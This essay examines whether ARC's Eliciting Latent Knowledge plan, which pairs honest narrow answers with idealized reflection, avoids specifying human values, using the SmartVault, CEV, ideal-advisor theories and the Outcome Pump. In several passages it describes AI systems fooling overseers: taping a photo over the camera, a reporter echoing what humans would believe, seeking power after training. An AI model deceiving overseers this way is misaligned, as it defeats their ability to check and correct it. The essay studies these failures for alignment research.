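# Does combining narrow elicitation with idealized reflection solve the problem of specifying human values, or only move it?

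## The proposal, the objection and the terms they use

Value specification is the problem of stating what an artificial intelligence (AI) should aim at, so that a system pursuing that aim gives people what they want. It is part of AI alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Most attempts have tried either to write human values down or to define them by what people would conclude if they reflected well.

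*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), suggested a way to postpone most of the problem of specifying human values. If an AI honestly answered plain factual questions, such as whether the people in a predicted future are really alive and well, humans could use the answers to stay safe and then take as long as they liked to work out what is good. Critics object that defining words like "safe" already requires solving much of the problem the plan was meant to postpone.

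### Why a list of values fails

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, a 2007 thought experiment by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes a person in a wheelchair whose mother is trapped in a burning building. The person owns an Outcome Pump, a mindless device that makes any outcome its user describes more probable. The user asks for the mother to get as far as possible from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the sky, taking her far from the building as requested. If the user adds a clause against explosions, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck.

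Adding clauses to the wish would not help much, because people rarely think of the plans they would find appalling, and so don't forbid them. The user also wants more than for the mother to be far from the fire, or even to survive. She must be unburned, not traumatised and still in touch with her family, and the rescue must involve only losses the user would accept (perhaps the family dog, but not a neighbour). Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless it contains a person's whole morality.

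Yudkowsky states this in terms of algorithmic (or Kolmogorov) complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a one-line program can print it. A program that reproduced every judgement a person would make about outcomes would have a finite length, because brains are finite, but Yudkowsky expects it to be long. In a preface from May 2024, he adds that the essay is about what one would have to get an AI to want, and is not a prediction that an AI would fail to understand human values.

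Understanding values is different from specifying them. Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) describes a solution to value specification as a function that people can consult for the value of any outcome. A model that only understands values might give deceptive answers or none. Barnett argued that GPT-4, then a leading language model, already distinguished good outcomes from bad about as well as an ordinary person, and that people could see its judgments, so specification was proving easier than Yudkowsky and his colleagues had suggested. This is decent evidence about everyday moral questions, but it bears less on ARC's worry, which is about cases where a model has information about an outcome that the people checking its answers cannot see.

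Another approach is a shortcut. Barnett quotes an older definition on which the goal is a function that infers human values from evidence about the world. Such a function might be much shorter to write down than the values themselves, but according to the same passage, critics had quickly found fatal flaws in every formal proposal of this kind as of 2017. Indirect normativity is one version of the shortcut. It specifies an AI's goal by reference to what people would conclude under good conditions. Idealized reflection is deliberation under conditions meant to make its conclusions trustworthy, and ARC's plan relies on a form of it.

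The proposal and the objection both concern what goal to specify. Whether a trained system would adopt that goal is a separate question. Christiano and colleagues grant that a system could score perfectly on a good goal in training and still seek power once in use.

### The SmartVault

ARC's running example is the SmartVault, an imaginary building that protects a diamond. It has a camera and many locks, motors and other devices. The owner can watch the camera feed but cannot operate the devices well enough to stop a sophisticated thief, so an AI operates them.

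The AI has a predictor, a model trained to predict the footage that would follow from the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions. People look at samples of predicted footage and say whether it looks good, and another model learns to predict their verdicts. A search procedure then uses both models to compare many sequences of actions, and the AI carries out the one with the best-looking predicted footage.

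The weakness is that the verdict depends only on the footage. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), an essay for general readers, gives the simplest case, in which somebody tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens and takes the real one. The footage looks the same as if the diamond were still there, so the plan gets the same score as a genuine defence. If a thief is too skilled to stop, it may be the only plan that scores well. Extra cameras would make the trick harder. Christiano and colleagues decline to rely on them, partly because a capable enough system might defeat any number of them, and partly because it seems a bad position to have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system guarding it.

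But the predictor correctly forecast that the footage would keep showing a diamond after the diamond had gone, so something in its internal computation must have tracked the photograph. ARC uses the term "latent knowledge" for information that a trained model has but does not show in its normal output. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting the model to report that information honestly.

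An obvious approach is to attach a second output, which ARC calls the reporter, to the predictor and train it to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can train it only on cases where they are sure of the answer. The hope is that the reporter will also answer correctly when they cannot tell.

Two kinds of reporter would pass this training. Suppose the predictor stores what is at every point in space, while the owner thinks of the diamond's location in rougher terms, such as in the vault, in the thief's bag or out of the country. One kind, a direct translator, finds the diamond among the predictor's coordinates and converts the result into the owner's terms. The other, a human simulator, ignores the coordinates and reports what a person who saw only the predicted footage and the list of actions would believe.

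The direct translator computes its answer from the predictor's internal state, *z*, while the human simulator computes its answer from everything a person gets to see, *v*. The trainers chose training cases in which *v* is enough to settle the question, so both reporters give the right answer and earn the same score. When a photograph covers the lens, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes". Nothing in the training data favours the direct translator, and a single labelling error would count against it, because the human simulator would reproduce the error and the direct translator would not.

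Much of ARC's report consists of proposed remedies, each followed by a case in which it might fail. Christiano put the chance that a solution exists for the worst case at perhaps 50%. That doubt is separate from the dispute over value specification, which is about what people could do with honest answers if they had them.

### Narrow and ambitious elicitation

Narrow elicitation is eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) limited to questions that people already understand and whose answer would be clear to anyone who knew what had happened. The events behind the answer can be arbitrarily strange. In the comments on *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's post announcing the work, Ajeya Cotra explained that a thief might steal a diamond using technology no one could explain to the owner within any reasonable budget. "Is the diamond in the room?" would still be a narrow question,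 because the owner understands what it means for the diamond to be gone.

Narrow elicitation also does not include teaching. Christiano and colleagues imagine overseers who blame influenza on miasma, or bad air, and use an AI whose predictions are based on viruses. The AI would not have to explain viruses to them. Where their idea of miasma is too vague to give a question a definite answer, ARC does not count a poor answer as a failure.

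Ambitious elicitation covers the remaining questions, which involve unfamiliar concepts, ambiguous cases, or whether someone has been manipulated. One example is "Is this alien form of life morally valuable?", which may need concepts that nobody has yet. Another is "Did that conversation push me towards a view I would reject if I saw how it worked?" Christiano and colleagues think the methods in their report probably could not achieve ambitious elicitation.

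The choice between narrow and ambitious elicitation affects the rest of the plan. A comment on the online question-and-answer thread *How is ARC planning to use ELK?* observes that the more ambitious the elicitation, the more it does to produce good human judgement, and the simpler the procedure around it can be. With narrow elicitation, the AI does less, so more depends on the people and the procedure that relies on them.

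### The plan, the objection and the reply

ARC's plan, if it works, means no one ever has to write down what is good. It has two parts. First, narrow answers let people distinguish futures in which they are safe from futures in which they only look safe on camera, and the AI chooses its actions accordingly while gathering resources that people can use later. Second, the people it keeps safe grow wiser and decide what they want done with the world. In the formal version, a person today judges only the near future and picks whom to trust next, usually themselves tomorrow, and whoever they pick does the same. ARC's researchers expect someone far along this chain to be able to judge matters that nobody can judge now.

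The objection is that the plan uses value-laden concepts, whose boundaries can't be drawn without information about what people value. The reference entry *Value-laden* gives "person" as an example. Suppose an AI trained on ordinary people and objects is shown a human brain frozen in the hope of later revival. By most simple physical measures, the brain is more like a rock than like the people in the training data. Yet many people would want it treated as a person until someone proved otherwise, because of what they care about. "Harm" and "safe" seem to be value-laden too. A drug that raises one hormone by 5% may not matter, while one that raises serotonin by 5% and changes a patient's moods may matter a great deal, and we can't tell which changes matter from chemistry alone. "Uncorrupted deliberation" seems even harder to define, since people disagree about which influences corrupt. Critics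 say that if the plan needs all these boundaries, it needs the knowledge of human values that it was meant to do without.

ARC replies that the plan does not need to settle every borderline case. It applies these concepts over short spans, such as the next day, and in conditions close to familiar ones, where it is clear how they apply. If it has become hard to say whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong. The AI should have steered away from that future, and it can do so without deciding the case of the frozen brain.

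### When a reduction hides the difficulty

Turning one problem into another is legitimate if the new problem is easier. Alignment researchers call a problem "alignment-complete" if solving it would solve alignment as a whole, and *Truth and Advantage*, a commentary on AI deception, applies the term to one way of preventing deception. The dispute over ARC's plan needs a similar test specific to values. This reference uses its own working test, which neither ARC nor its critics have endorsed. A reduction hides the difficulty when the terms it takes for granted need as much information about human values as the original problem did.

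Yudkowsky's measure makes the test a little more exact. Let *F* be everything the AI has learned about the facts, *V* a complete ranking of outcomes by how good they are, and *T* the plan's terms, restricted to the cases in which the plan uses them. Write *K*(*V* | *F*) for the length of the shortest program that produces *V* with *F* already available, and likewise for *T*. The reduction makes progress if *K*(*T* | *F*) is much smaller than *K*(*V* | *F*), and hides the difficulty if it is about as large. No general procedure computes these lengths, so in practice we have to compare them by argument.

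The restriction on *T* affects what counts. If the plan only ever requires judging whether someone has eaten and is uninjured tomorrow, hard cases about frozen brains add nothing to the count. If following the plan would lead people into hard cases anyway, those cases count in full. Purely factual difficulty does not count. Translating a vast table of coordinates into "in the thief's bag" may be very complicated without involving anyone's values. For a short phrase such as "whatever she would conclude on reflection", the count must include the information needed to apply the phrase correctly. That information may be much longer than the phrase, even though *F* includes facts about human brains and the phrase might therefore seem to specify *V* with almost no added information.

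Two weaker complaints are easy to confuse with a failure of this test. One is that the plan's terms need some information about human values, which is surely true. A commenter under *General alignment plus human values*, a post about whether an AI can be safe without learning human values, accepts that "dangerous" depends on what people value and calls this "a very weak conclusion". GPT-3, a language model from 2020, already had a great deal of this information. The commenter suggests that a good personal assistant knows something of what an employer wants, asks when unsure, and doesn't need to know the employer's views on exotic philosophical cases.

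The other complaint is that the terms are vague, but vagueness is often harmless. If the diamond comes to rest across the threshold of the vault, it may be unclear whether it is still "in the room", and people can accept that ambiguity without a theory of the good. Vagueness hurts the plan only when the plan requires a decision on a borderline case, and it becomes a problem about values only when the right decision depends on what people care about. ARC could concede both complaints about "safe" and keep its plan. The objection works only if the plan requires, at some point, nearly as much knowledge of human values as a direct answer would have.

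## Before 2021: arguments that "ideal reflection" and "safe" already presuppose values

The objection to ARC's plan is older than the plan. By 2021, philosophers had spent decades arguing over what it means to say that someone "would conclude" something under good conditions, and AI theorists had argued that nobody can define "safe" or "harmless" without drawing on human values. Some of these arguments support only the weak claim that defining reflection or safety brings back part of the difficulty of specifying human values. Only the strong claim, that it brings back all of the difficulty, counts against ARC's plan.

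### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

Coherent Extrapolated Volition (CEV) is an early and influential form of indirect normativity. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, introduces it with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, when it is actually in box B. Fred's decision is to ask for box A, but his volition is what he would ask for if he knew better. An AI built to help Fred should follow his volition.

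CEV applies the same idea to humanity as a whole. The AI would act on what people would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and if they had matured together, to the extent that their wishes then agreed. Yudkowsky calls the procedure that derives a volition from a brain the "dynamic", and points out that giving a procedure this name doesn't make it a good one. For example, somebody could follow a definite procedure of imagining a potted plant in Fred's place and reading his volition off the waving leaves, but Fred would object to it.

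In the diamond case, Fred only lacks a fact, so it is easy to say what makes one procedure better than another. Yudkowsky also describes a harder case, in which Fred decides to kill a man called Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people. The AI examines Fred's mind and finds that he hates Steve, that he also believes hatred never justifies killing, and that a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include the killing. Most readers will agree, but the procedure reached that result by reducing Fred's hatred and keeping his moral belief, and it could have done the reverse. Yudkowsky's defence is that the adjustment follows Fred's own wish to become someone who doesn't hate. This works when a person's wishes about themselves are fairly consistent, but it gives no answer when they conflict.

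Yudkowsky calls such conflict "muddle". He uses "spread" for unpredictability in an extrapolation's result, and "distance" for how hard the result would be to explain to the person as they are now. As these grow, he wants the AI to heed warnings much more readily than positive instructions. Suppose people's remote future selves would probably place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could follow. That would be a decent reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes, but a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake. If the confusion gets too great, he wants the AI to stop and call a programmer.

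The programmers also have to decide whose volition to start from. Yudkowsky would start with the people alive today and let the result determine whether chimpanzees get a say. He rejects extrapolating each mind separately, partly because of infants. A six-month-old's mind doesn't contain the aim of becoming an adult human, so a procedure that extrapolated only from the infant's mind might turn the infant into something else. Yudkowsky admits that a later civilization might see nothing wrong with this, but he would rather not build that choice into the starting point.

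Yudkowsky intended CEV as a starting procedure, because he did not expect programmers to get all this right the first time. It would work out what procedure humanity would prefer, then rewrite or replace itself. It could be imperfect, but it had to be good enough to recognise an improvement, since "one cannot bootstrap from a vacuum". Yudkowsky allowed that different satisfactory starting points might lead to different stable end points, each best by its own standard. This did not much worry him, as long as people ended up somewhere nice to live.

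But "satisfactory" and "nice" are value judgements that someone has to make at the outset. Yudkowsky considered appointing a person, the Last Judge, to look at the predicted outcome and approve or veto it. Americans of 1800, though, might have vetoed the America of 2000 if shown it, out of disgust at interracial marriage. So his account supports at least the weak claim. Whether it also supports the strong claim depends on how good the starting procedure has to be.

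### An exact definition

Yudkowsky described the dynamic only in outline. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, wrote one down exactly, nine years before he co-wrote ARC's report. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, gives the informal idea as a definition:

*U*(*w*) = the value I would give to world *w* after idealized reflection

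Here *U* is a utility function, which assigns each possible world a number for how good it is. Christiano's version replaces the words on the right with a computation. It searches through possible programs for one that accounts for recordings of a real person's brain. That program, *H*, stands for the person. The definition then places *H* in a simulated environment, *T*, which contains a computer of unlimited power. The simulated person can make comfortable surroundings, create colleagues, do as much philosophy as they like and finally output a number. That number is the utility, and the AI's goal is to maximize it.

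It can make sense for the AI to try to raise a number that a fixed calculation determines, because the simulated people can use their computer to work out what the AI is doing in the real world and choose the number accordingly. In the discussion thread *formalizing value extrapolation*, Christiano explained that this would let them control the AI's behaviour in detail, for example by encouraging it to replace itself with a different sort of system.

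The AI would need only sensible beliefs about how the calculation would come out, and would not have to run it. People today can be fairly sure that anyone reflecting in such conditions would condemn torture, so an AI that reasons as well as they do could be too.

A commenter in the thread challenged this step with a variation in which the definition includes only a cryptographic hash of the brain recordings, a short code that nobody can turn back into the data except by trying every possibility. The definition begins with that enormous search and then proceeds as before. It still picks out the same number, but an AI with nothing else to go on could no longer infer from it that torture is bad. A goal can therefore be well defined and still be useless to the system pursuing it.

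Christiano claimed only that the definition was, to his knowledge, the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He did not recommend building an AI with this goal, and he wrote that the definition did not adequately solve the problem of controlling AI. He later replaced it, partly because a powerful AI might be unable to reason about anything so abstract.

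Other commenters doubted that the simulated person would give a reliable answer. Someone shut in a box for life to settle a moral question might grow resentful or ill, and answer out of spite. Christiano replied that a person with unlimited computing power would make themselves comfortable and find company. He conceded a different risk, that they would soon realise they were in a hypothetical situation and might then change their view of whether people in hypotheticals matter. They might also become absorbed in simulated pleasures and never address the question. Another commenter thought that one person could not build a community of simulated colleagues and also keep everyone's values from drifting.

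A separate post, *extrapolating values without outsourcing*, objects that Christiano formalized a way to safely hand the work of extrapolating values to simulated people, but left out how they would do it. That's accurate, but indirect normativity is meant to hand over that work, so the omission is a fault only if the simulated people are likely to do it badly.

It is hard to say what "badly" means here without relying on values. If someone's values change over a century of thought, their reflection might have succeeded or failed, and the definition gives no way to tell which. Neither Christiano's procedure nor the potted plant contains a list of values, so preferring one to the other takes a judgement about which ways of changing one's mind are good.

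### The philosophers' ideal advisor

Moral philosophers had encountered this problem long before. Henry Sidgwick, Richard Brandt and John Harsanyi all discussed accounts on which a person's good depends on what they would want if they were better informed and thought more clearly. In an ideal-advisor theory, a fully informed version of the person chooses on the actual person's behalf. In a 2012 paper, Muehlhauser and Helm recommended theories of this kind for setting the goals of very powerful AI, so the philosophers' objections apply there too.

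In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel disputed the assumption that one mind could hold all the relevant information. To tell you which life to lead, an advisor has to know what each life would be like. Nobody can fully appreciate some experiences second-hand, so the advisor presumably has to live through each life. But memories of other lives change what a life is like. Sobel's example is an Amish life, which partly consists in not knowing many others. An advisor who remembers a hundred sophisticated lives will not find out what it is like.

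The advisor could instead forget each life before starting the next and get all the memories back at the end. Sobel doubted that anyone would be fit to judge after that. Each life also comes with its own sense of what matters, and it isn't clear what standard the advisor would use to compare them.

Connie Rosati, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), asked why a person should listen to an advisor who is a fully informed version of themselves. Taking in all that information would require more memory, imagination and emotional range than any human has. It would also require a different character, since a timid person may fail to appreciate an adventurous life however many facts they learn about it. But an advisor changed this much may no longer be the same person in any sense that matters, in which case the advisor's preferences would have no special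 authority over the actual person.

Both objections are strong against a definition that requires full information, but much weaker against a procedure that improves people a little at a time, because no step requires a person to have lived every possible life.

David Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005) raised a problem that affects even slight idealization. To find out the time, you would trust someone with good eyesight and a working clock, because these help a person get the time right, and the time doesn't depend on what that person says. A philosopher who thinks values exist independently of anyone's opinion can justify ideal conditions this way. Ideal-advisor theorists can't, because they hold that the advisor's verdict makes a thing good. On their view there is no independent answer for the conditions to help anyone reach, so it is unclear why a calm, informed verdict should count for more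 than a drunken one. If they reply that calm verdicts give more acceptable results, they are choosing the conditions to fit values they already hold.

Sobel answered this challenge in 2009 by arguing that people want things as they take them to be. Someone who reaches for a glass of petrol, thinking it is gin, does not want petrol. Correcting the mistake reveals what this person cares about without assuming any values beyond their own. Accurate information helps people learn the facts about their options, and those facts don't depend on their opinions, even if the value of the options does. The philosopher Dale Dorsey argues that both critics and defenders of idealization have overlooked how different its roles can be. He thinks subjectivism does require idealized attitudes, but not in the way most subjectivists suppose.

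Sobel's reply seems right, and it also justifies the kind of help that narrow elicitation would give, such as an honest answer about what is in the glass. But it does not obviously explain why reflection should be calm, patient or sympathetic.

### Which idealization?

Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, starts from much the same gap. He lists eight people whose desires seem open to correction, and thinks only one is making a straightforward factual mistake. Alfred wants his puppy to be happy, but the puppy is a robot with no feelings. Among the others, Betty supports a cause passionately, but mainly to impress a friend, and Harriet wants a colleague to suffer but wishes she didn't. To correct these other desires, a procedure has to discard a desire because of its origins or let one part of a person overrule another, and the facts alone do not settle which part should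 win.

Giving people all the facts may make this worse. Carlsmith imagines a descendant of himself, Galaxy Joe, who has a brain the size of a galaxy and wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors. Galaxy Joe can't explain the appeal, though he mentions abstract jazz. He thinks the patterns are probably not conscious, but insists that making a world of happy puppies instead would be a dreadful mistake. He may have seen something precious that his earlier self can't see, or he may have gone wrong along the way.

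The same doubt arises on a human scale. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods or logical errors, yet reliably turns altruists into egoists. It is not obvious whether an altruist's ideal reflection should include reading it. Anyone who has finished the book will say it should. Two people who start out the same and read the same books might also end up with different values because they read them in a different order.

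Letting each person choose the procedure by their own present standards may not work, because people are often torn about procedures too, and some would choose one that locked in a false belief before they could discover the mistake. Asking which procedure they would choose after idealization is circular, because the answer depends on how they were idealized. This test also rules out very little, since someone brainwashed into devotion to making paperclips could sincerely endorse the brainwashing.

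More checking doesn't obviously end the regress. Carlsmith considers defining value by what ten copies of him would want after thinking for a thousand years, with another ten copies reviewing every step. He then wonders why he shouldn't use a hundred copies, or a billion years.

He concludes that no single procedure has special authority to define a person's values, and that choosing one itself involves value judgements. He doesn't think this makes reflection worthless. Different procedures might converge, and even if they don't, they would probably agree on a lot, since hardly any plausible version of him would want to torture cats or eat as many bricks as possible. People can also defer to a wiser version of themselves on some questions without treating that version's word as final.

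In a reply beneath the essay, a commenter, apparently Christiano, agrees that idealization fails as a definition of goodness but defends it as a rule of thumb for people who are busy averting catastrophe. They can take small steps, such as removing a risk of extinction, and trust their better-placed selves to choose the next step. The commenter adds that even the simplest steps are value-laden, since they may shift the balance between a person's conflicting desires or, in a group, the balance of power. If Christiano did write this, a co-author of ARC's plan accepts the weak claim about reflection.

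### The rescue wish

People can't reflect if they don't survive, so the plan also needs an account of safety. Yudkowsky's story of the burning building is the classic argument that nobody can write a short account. We can judge how much the argument proves from the details of the Outcome Pump, the device in the story.

The device works by resetting time. The user attaches a reset probability to each outcome, and the device reruns events until an outcome survives. If heads has a 99% chance of a reset and tails has a 1% chance, a fair coin comes up tails 99 times out of 100. In general, the chance of getting outcome *o* is proportional to

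*P*(*o*) × (1 − *r*(*o*))

where *P*(*o*) is how likely the outcome was anyway and *r*(*o*) is its reset probability.

The device also has an Emergency Regret Button, a general-purpose fix that supplements the clauses a user can add to a wish. The device steers strongly away from any future in which the user presses the button, so it should avoid whatever would upset them. In the story, a burning beam crushes the user before they can reach the button. The absence of an objection may therefore mean only that nobody was able to object. This is the same problem as in SmartVault, with an unpressed button in place of reassuring footage. Narrow elicitation ought to catch this sort of failure, since "Is the user alive and able to reach the button?" is a plain question.

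The danger depends on how strongly the device favors some outcomes over others. Suppose a fire crew would rescue the mother one time in ten, she would jump from a window one time in a hundred, and the building would explode one time in a million. If the wish is only that she be outside, all three outcomes get the same weight, so their relative odds don't change. The fire crew then rescues her about ten times in eleven, she jumps about one time in eleven, and the explosion almost never happens. Now suppose the wish rewards distance so steeply that landing far down the street gets a million times the weight of standing outside the door. The explosion, previously a negligible danger, then happens about nine times in ten. This extreme case is the relevant one for ARC's worry, which is about an AI that compares a great many plans and picks the one that looks best.

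The user cared about their mother's life but asked for distance. Yudkowsky uses harder cases to argue that asking directly for her life and health would not be enough either. A beam might have crushed her foot, or everything but her head, with a cryonics team waiting outside to freeze it. Saving her might require the death of one murderer, or two, or the destruction of every surviving copy of a fugue by Bach.

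A cautious plan could avoid some of these by ruling out any future in which it is unclear whether she has survived. The trade-offs are harder to avoid, because in a real fire every option may involve a loss, and whatever controls the outcome has to rank the losses. If a plan for keeping people safe often faced such choices, it would need a large share of human values from the start, but we can't infer from one fire how often it would face them.

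Yudkowsky draws the strong conclusion that a safe wish would have to contain a whole morality. He adds that a device which met this condition wouldn't need a wish, because it could just do what the person should have wished for. The conclusion follows if the device can search every possible route to an outcome and any human value might matter on one of them, but not for a limited request in circumstances where only a few values are at stake.

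### Value-laden concepts and partial preferences

Arbital's entry on value-laden concepts, the source of the frozen-brain example, extends the worry from wishes to ordinary words. It calls a concept value-laden if an AI would need a lot of complicated information about human goals and desires to apply it reliably. The entry relates this to David Hume's distinction between what is and what ought to be. When people decide what counts as a person or as harm, they use information about what ought to be, often without noticing.

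This definition conflates depending on values with depending on many of them. The frozen brain example shows only that a concept can depend on values. "Harm" is better evidence that a concept can depend on many. Cutting someone's hair is a small harm if done without permission, but not if they asked for it. A surgeon's incision may be deeper than a mugger's but less harmful. Losing a receipt matters much less than losing the only photograph of a dead parent. Explaining the differences between these cases would require listing a fair part of what people care about. But people can recognize that someone bleeding heavily has come to harm without having the whole list.

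Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argued in a 2019 post, *Partial preferences needed; partial preferences sufficient*, that defining certain safety properties requires some information about human preferences, but not a complete account of them. Researchers had hoped to define these properties without mentioning what people want. One is low impact, which means doing a task without changing much else. Another is corrigibility, which means letting people correct the system or switch it off.

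Armstrong argued that these definitions must rely at least partly on preferences. Any formal measure of impact classes some actions as safe, but one can always construct a set of preferences under which those actions are catastrophic. Creatures who cared above all about the exact arrangement of the pebbles on a beach would see an enormous impact in a robot's walk down to the sea and back. We would call the walk harmless because we don't mind where the pebbles are. Corrigibility has the same problem. Letting people correct a system is worth little if the system can talk them into anything, and telling manipulation from good advice requires some idea of how people want others to influence them.

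This half of the argument is easy to overrate. It covers every preference that anyone could construct, including ones no human has ever held. Ruling those out takes information about people, but perhaps not much. A designer who considers only the preferences that people are at all likely to have starts in a much better position.

The other half of Armstrong's argument is more encouraging for ARC. A low-impact system has to know roughly which changes people mind, but not how they would choose between two excellent futures or what they would decide about population ethics after a thousand years. A corrigible system can likewise leave most questions about what is good to the people correcting it. Armstrong's position therefore supports the weak claim but gives a reason to resist the strong one.

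Armstrong leaves open how partial the preferences can be, and the answer probably varies with the setting. In a 2022 podcast interview (AXRP episode 18), he discusses "concept extrapolation", which means extending a concept sensibly to situations unlike those in which it was learned. Physicists had to do this with mass when they adopted special relativity, and an image classifier trained on hot dogs has to do it with an unfamiliar combination of sausage and bread. Similarly, a rough idea of harm that works well in a kitchen may fail in a world with no kitchens or no bodies.

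### How much of the difficulty returns

Enoch and Carlsmith make a good case that choosing a form of reflection is a value judgement, but a value judgement can be small when measured by program length, the measure introduced earlier. If there were a million candidate procedures for reflection, each easy to describe, picking one would take only about 20 bits, because 2²⁰ is about a million. A complete ranking of outcomes would presumably take vastly more. Those 20 bits might still be very hard to get right, which is a serious problem for anyone choosing a procedure, but a different problem from having to write down all of human values.

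The strong claim about reflection would follow if no simple procedure were good enough. An acceptable procedure would then have to list which novels to avoid, which pleasures count as addictions, and so on for thousands of influences, until the list contained most of what people value. Carlsmith's examples make this a real possibility for reflection that runs very long or changes people a lot, but they give much less reason to expect it for reflection over a person's next day. The objections in Sobel's 1994 paper and in Rosati's don't really support either claim, since they mainly show that a single, fully informed advisor may be impossible or may lack authority.

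For safety, the rescue wish is the best support for the strong claim, provided that a powerful search is involved and the plan often involves choosing between losses. Otherwise, it supports the weak claim, as do the frozen brain and Armstrong's argument that some preferences are needed. The dispute therefore depends on how many hard cases ARC's restriction to short spans and familiar conditions would keep out of the plan.

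## December 2021: ARC's case that safety can be judged locally

Christiano and colleagues argue that, as long as things are going well, the restriction to short spans and familiar conditions excludes nearly all the hard cases. They sketch the argument in two appendices to ARC's report, one on the questions that narrow elicitation should be able to answer and the other on how to turn the answers into a goal for a powerful AI. They think there is "a good chance" that narrow elicitation is enough for safety, and they would start with narrow questions either way.

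### Why ambiguity is a bad sign

Suppose thieves grind the diamond to powder and leave half of it on the pedestal. People could argue about whether "the diamond" is still in the vault, but the owner doesn't need an answer, because a working security system would have prevented the theft in the first place.

Christiano and colleagues think that keeping people safe is much the same. In a future that is going well, people eat breakfast and go to work, and it is obvious that they are alive. If it has become unclear whether somebody is alive, healthy or happy, something has already happened to them that the AI should have prevented. The AI therefore only has to avoid unclear cases, not classify them correctly.

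The argument relies on the difference between drawing a boundary and staying well inside it. Let *S* be the set of futures in which people are safe, on whatever turns out to be the right account of safety, and let *C* be the set in which they are obviously safe. Describing the boundary of *S* might take a great deal of information about human values, because the description would have to settle the frozen brain and every case like it. The AI can ignore that boundary if every future in *C* is also in *S*, and if it can nearly always find a good enough plan that leads into *C*. If it then wrongly rejects a safe future, people usually have other options, but they could lose everything if it wrongly accepts a bad one.

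Ordinary life already contains unclear cases, though. Doctors can disagree about whether a patient on a ventilator is dead. A man with slightly raised blood pressure may or may not count as healthy, and a widow may be unhappy for reasons that no AI should try to remove. On any given day, many of the world's eight billion people will be in some such state, so one unclear case can't show that an AI has failed. The argument still works if we read it as a comparison between futures. The widow grieves in all of them, so her grief doesn't affect the choice. A future would be suspect if it contained many more unclear cases than the alternatives, or new kinds of unclear cases. The argument is also more convincing for "alive" than for "happy", since nearly everyone is plainly alive or dead, and far fewer people are plainly happy.

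A more serious gap is that ARC doesn't count a poor answer to an ambiguous question as a failure. If an AI froze everybody's brain and reported that they were all alive, it might not have violated ARC's standard of honesty, and its plan would score well. People can avoid unclear cases only if they can tell that a case is unclear, and ARC's way of finding out is to ask a different question.

### Asking why things look normal

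People who watch footage of a good future imagine a simple explanation for it. The AI met everyone's needs, so people went on living normal lives, and working cameras recorded them. This is the footage's normal causal history. Christiano and colleagues list other histories that would produce the same pictures. The data might not come from the camera. The camera might be pointing at a moving picture or at human-shaped automata. The people might be actors who have learned to seem happy, or the original people with tiny computers controlling some of their neurons.

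In most of these histories, somebody has done extra work to make things look normal. A video could show almost anything, so if it shows a woman making tea in her usual way, that is because its maker reproduced her habits. The real woman makes tea that way without anyone's help. ARC therefore wants to ask why the shape on the screen looks like the human who was there yesterday, rather than whether it counts as a human.

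Suppose someone has kidnapped a woman and put a double in her kitchen. An honest AI can't say that the double is a normal person who hasn't changed much since yesterday, because the kidnapper created the likeness. The AI doesn't have to explain how the kidnapper did it, which might involve technology that no human understands. Christiano and colleagues would even accept the answer that the likeness came about by chance. That answer should be strange enough to make people reject the plan.

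Two examples about a man called Bob show how much ARC expects the AI to report about interference with a brain. Alice asks Bob to pick a number between 1 and 10, and he says 7. If tiny machines in his brain swayed his choice, ARC would still accept "randomness" as the explanation, since people have no better explanation of such choices. Alice then asks for the capital of France, and Bob says "Paris". People explain this by saying that Bob knows the answer and is inclined to be honest, which they can believe without knowing how memory works. If somebody has replaced that part of his brain with a machine that computes the answer and makes him say it, then "he learned it in school" is plainly false, even though he still says "Paris".

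ARC treats objects the same way. If someone secretly swaps the chair you were sitting on for an identical one at 7:05 pm, an AI would be wrong to report that the chair looks the same at 7:06 because nothing has happened to it. This holds even if the AI describes the world as constantly changing physical fields and has no notion of a lasting object. If the culprit replaces the chair one tiny piece at a time, people can disagree about whether it is still the same chair, as philosophers do about the ship of Theseus, but it would be unreasonable to claim that nothing happened to it.

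The approach can work even when people hold a mistaken theory. If ten guests fall ill after a party, overseers who believe in miasma will blame bad air. ARC would want the AI to go along with this if the guests caught a virus there, because "miasma" is then the overseers' word for something real at the party that made them ill together. The AI should not go along with it if a bioterrorist used the guest list to poison them. Christiano and colleagues admit that the boundary is fuzzier here, because the overseers' theory is less accurate.

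ARC's strawberry example is the most useful one for the frozen brain. Someone asks an AI to make a strawberry on a plate from scratch. Nobody can say exactly which arrangements of atoms count as a strawberry, so ARC doesn't expect a reliable answer to "Is that really a strawberry?" But people can ask where it came from. If it grew on a strawberry plant, the AI can say so in terms they understand. If the AI assembled it by some alien process, its best answer may be that the atoms happened to come together that way, which nobody would confuse with growing on a plant. The AI might have built the plant too, so people can ask whether the plant grew from another strawberry plant's seed, and keep going back. Eventually they reach a plant that was growing before the AI had done anything unusual, and nobody doubts that it was a strawberry plant.

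The same method works for the AI that froze everybody. It is still hard to say whether the frozen people are alive, but ordinary sleep is clearly not why they are lying still. People can therefore recognize that a case is unclear without first working out the right answer to it.

This weakens the charge that ARC's terms are value-laden. Two people who disagree about whether a frozen brain is a person can still agree about how it came to be frozen. Which explanation an observer has in mind and whether it is true are both factual questions. Some judgement remains, because many unusual histories are harmless. For example, a man may look well today because he had a kidney transplant last year. But once people know about the transplant, they can decide for themselves whether they mind it, so that decision doesn't have to be built into the question.

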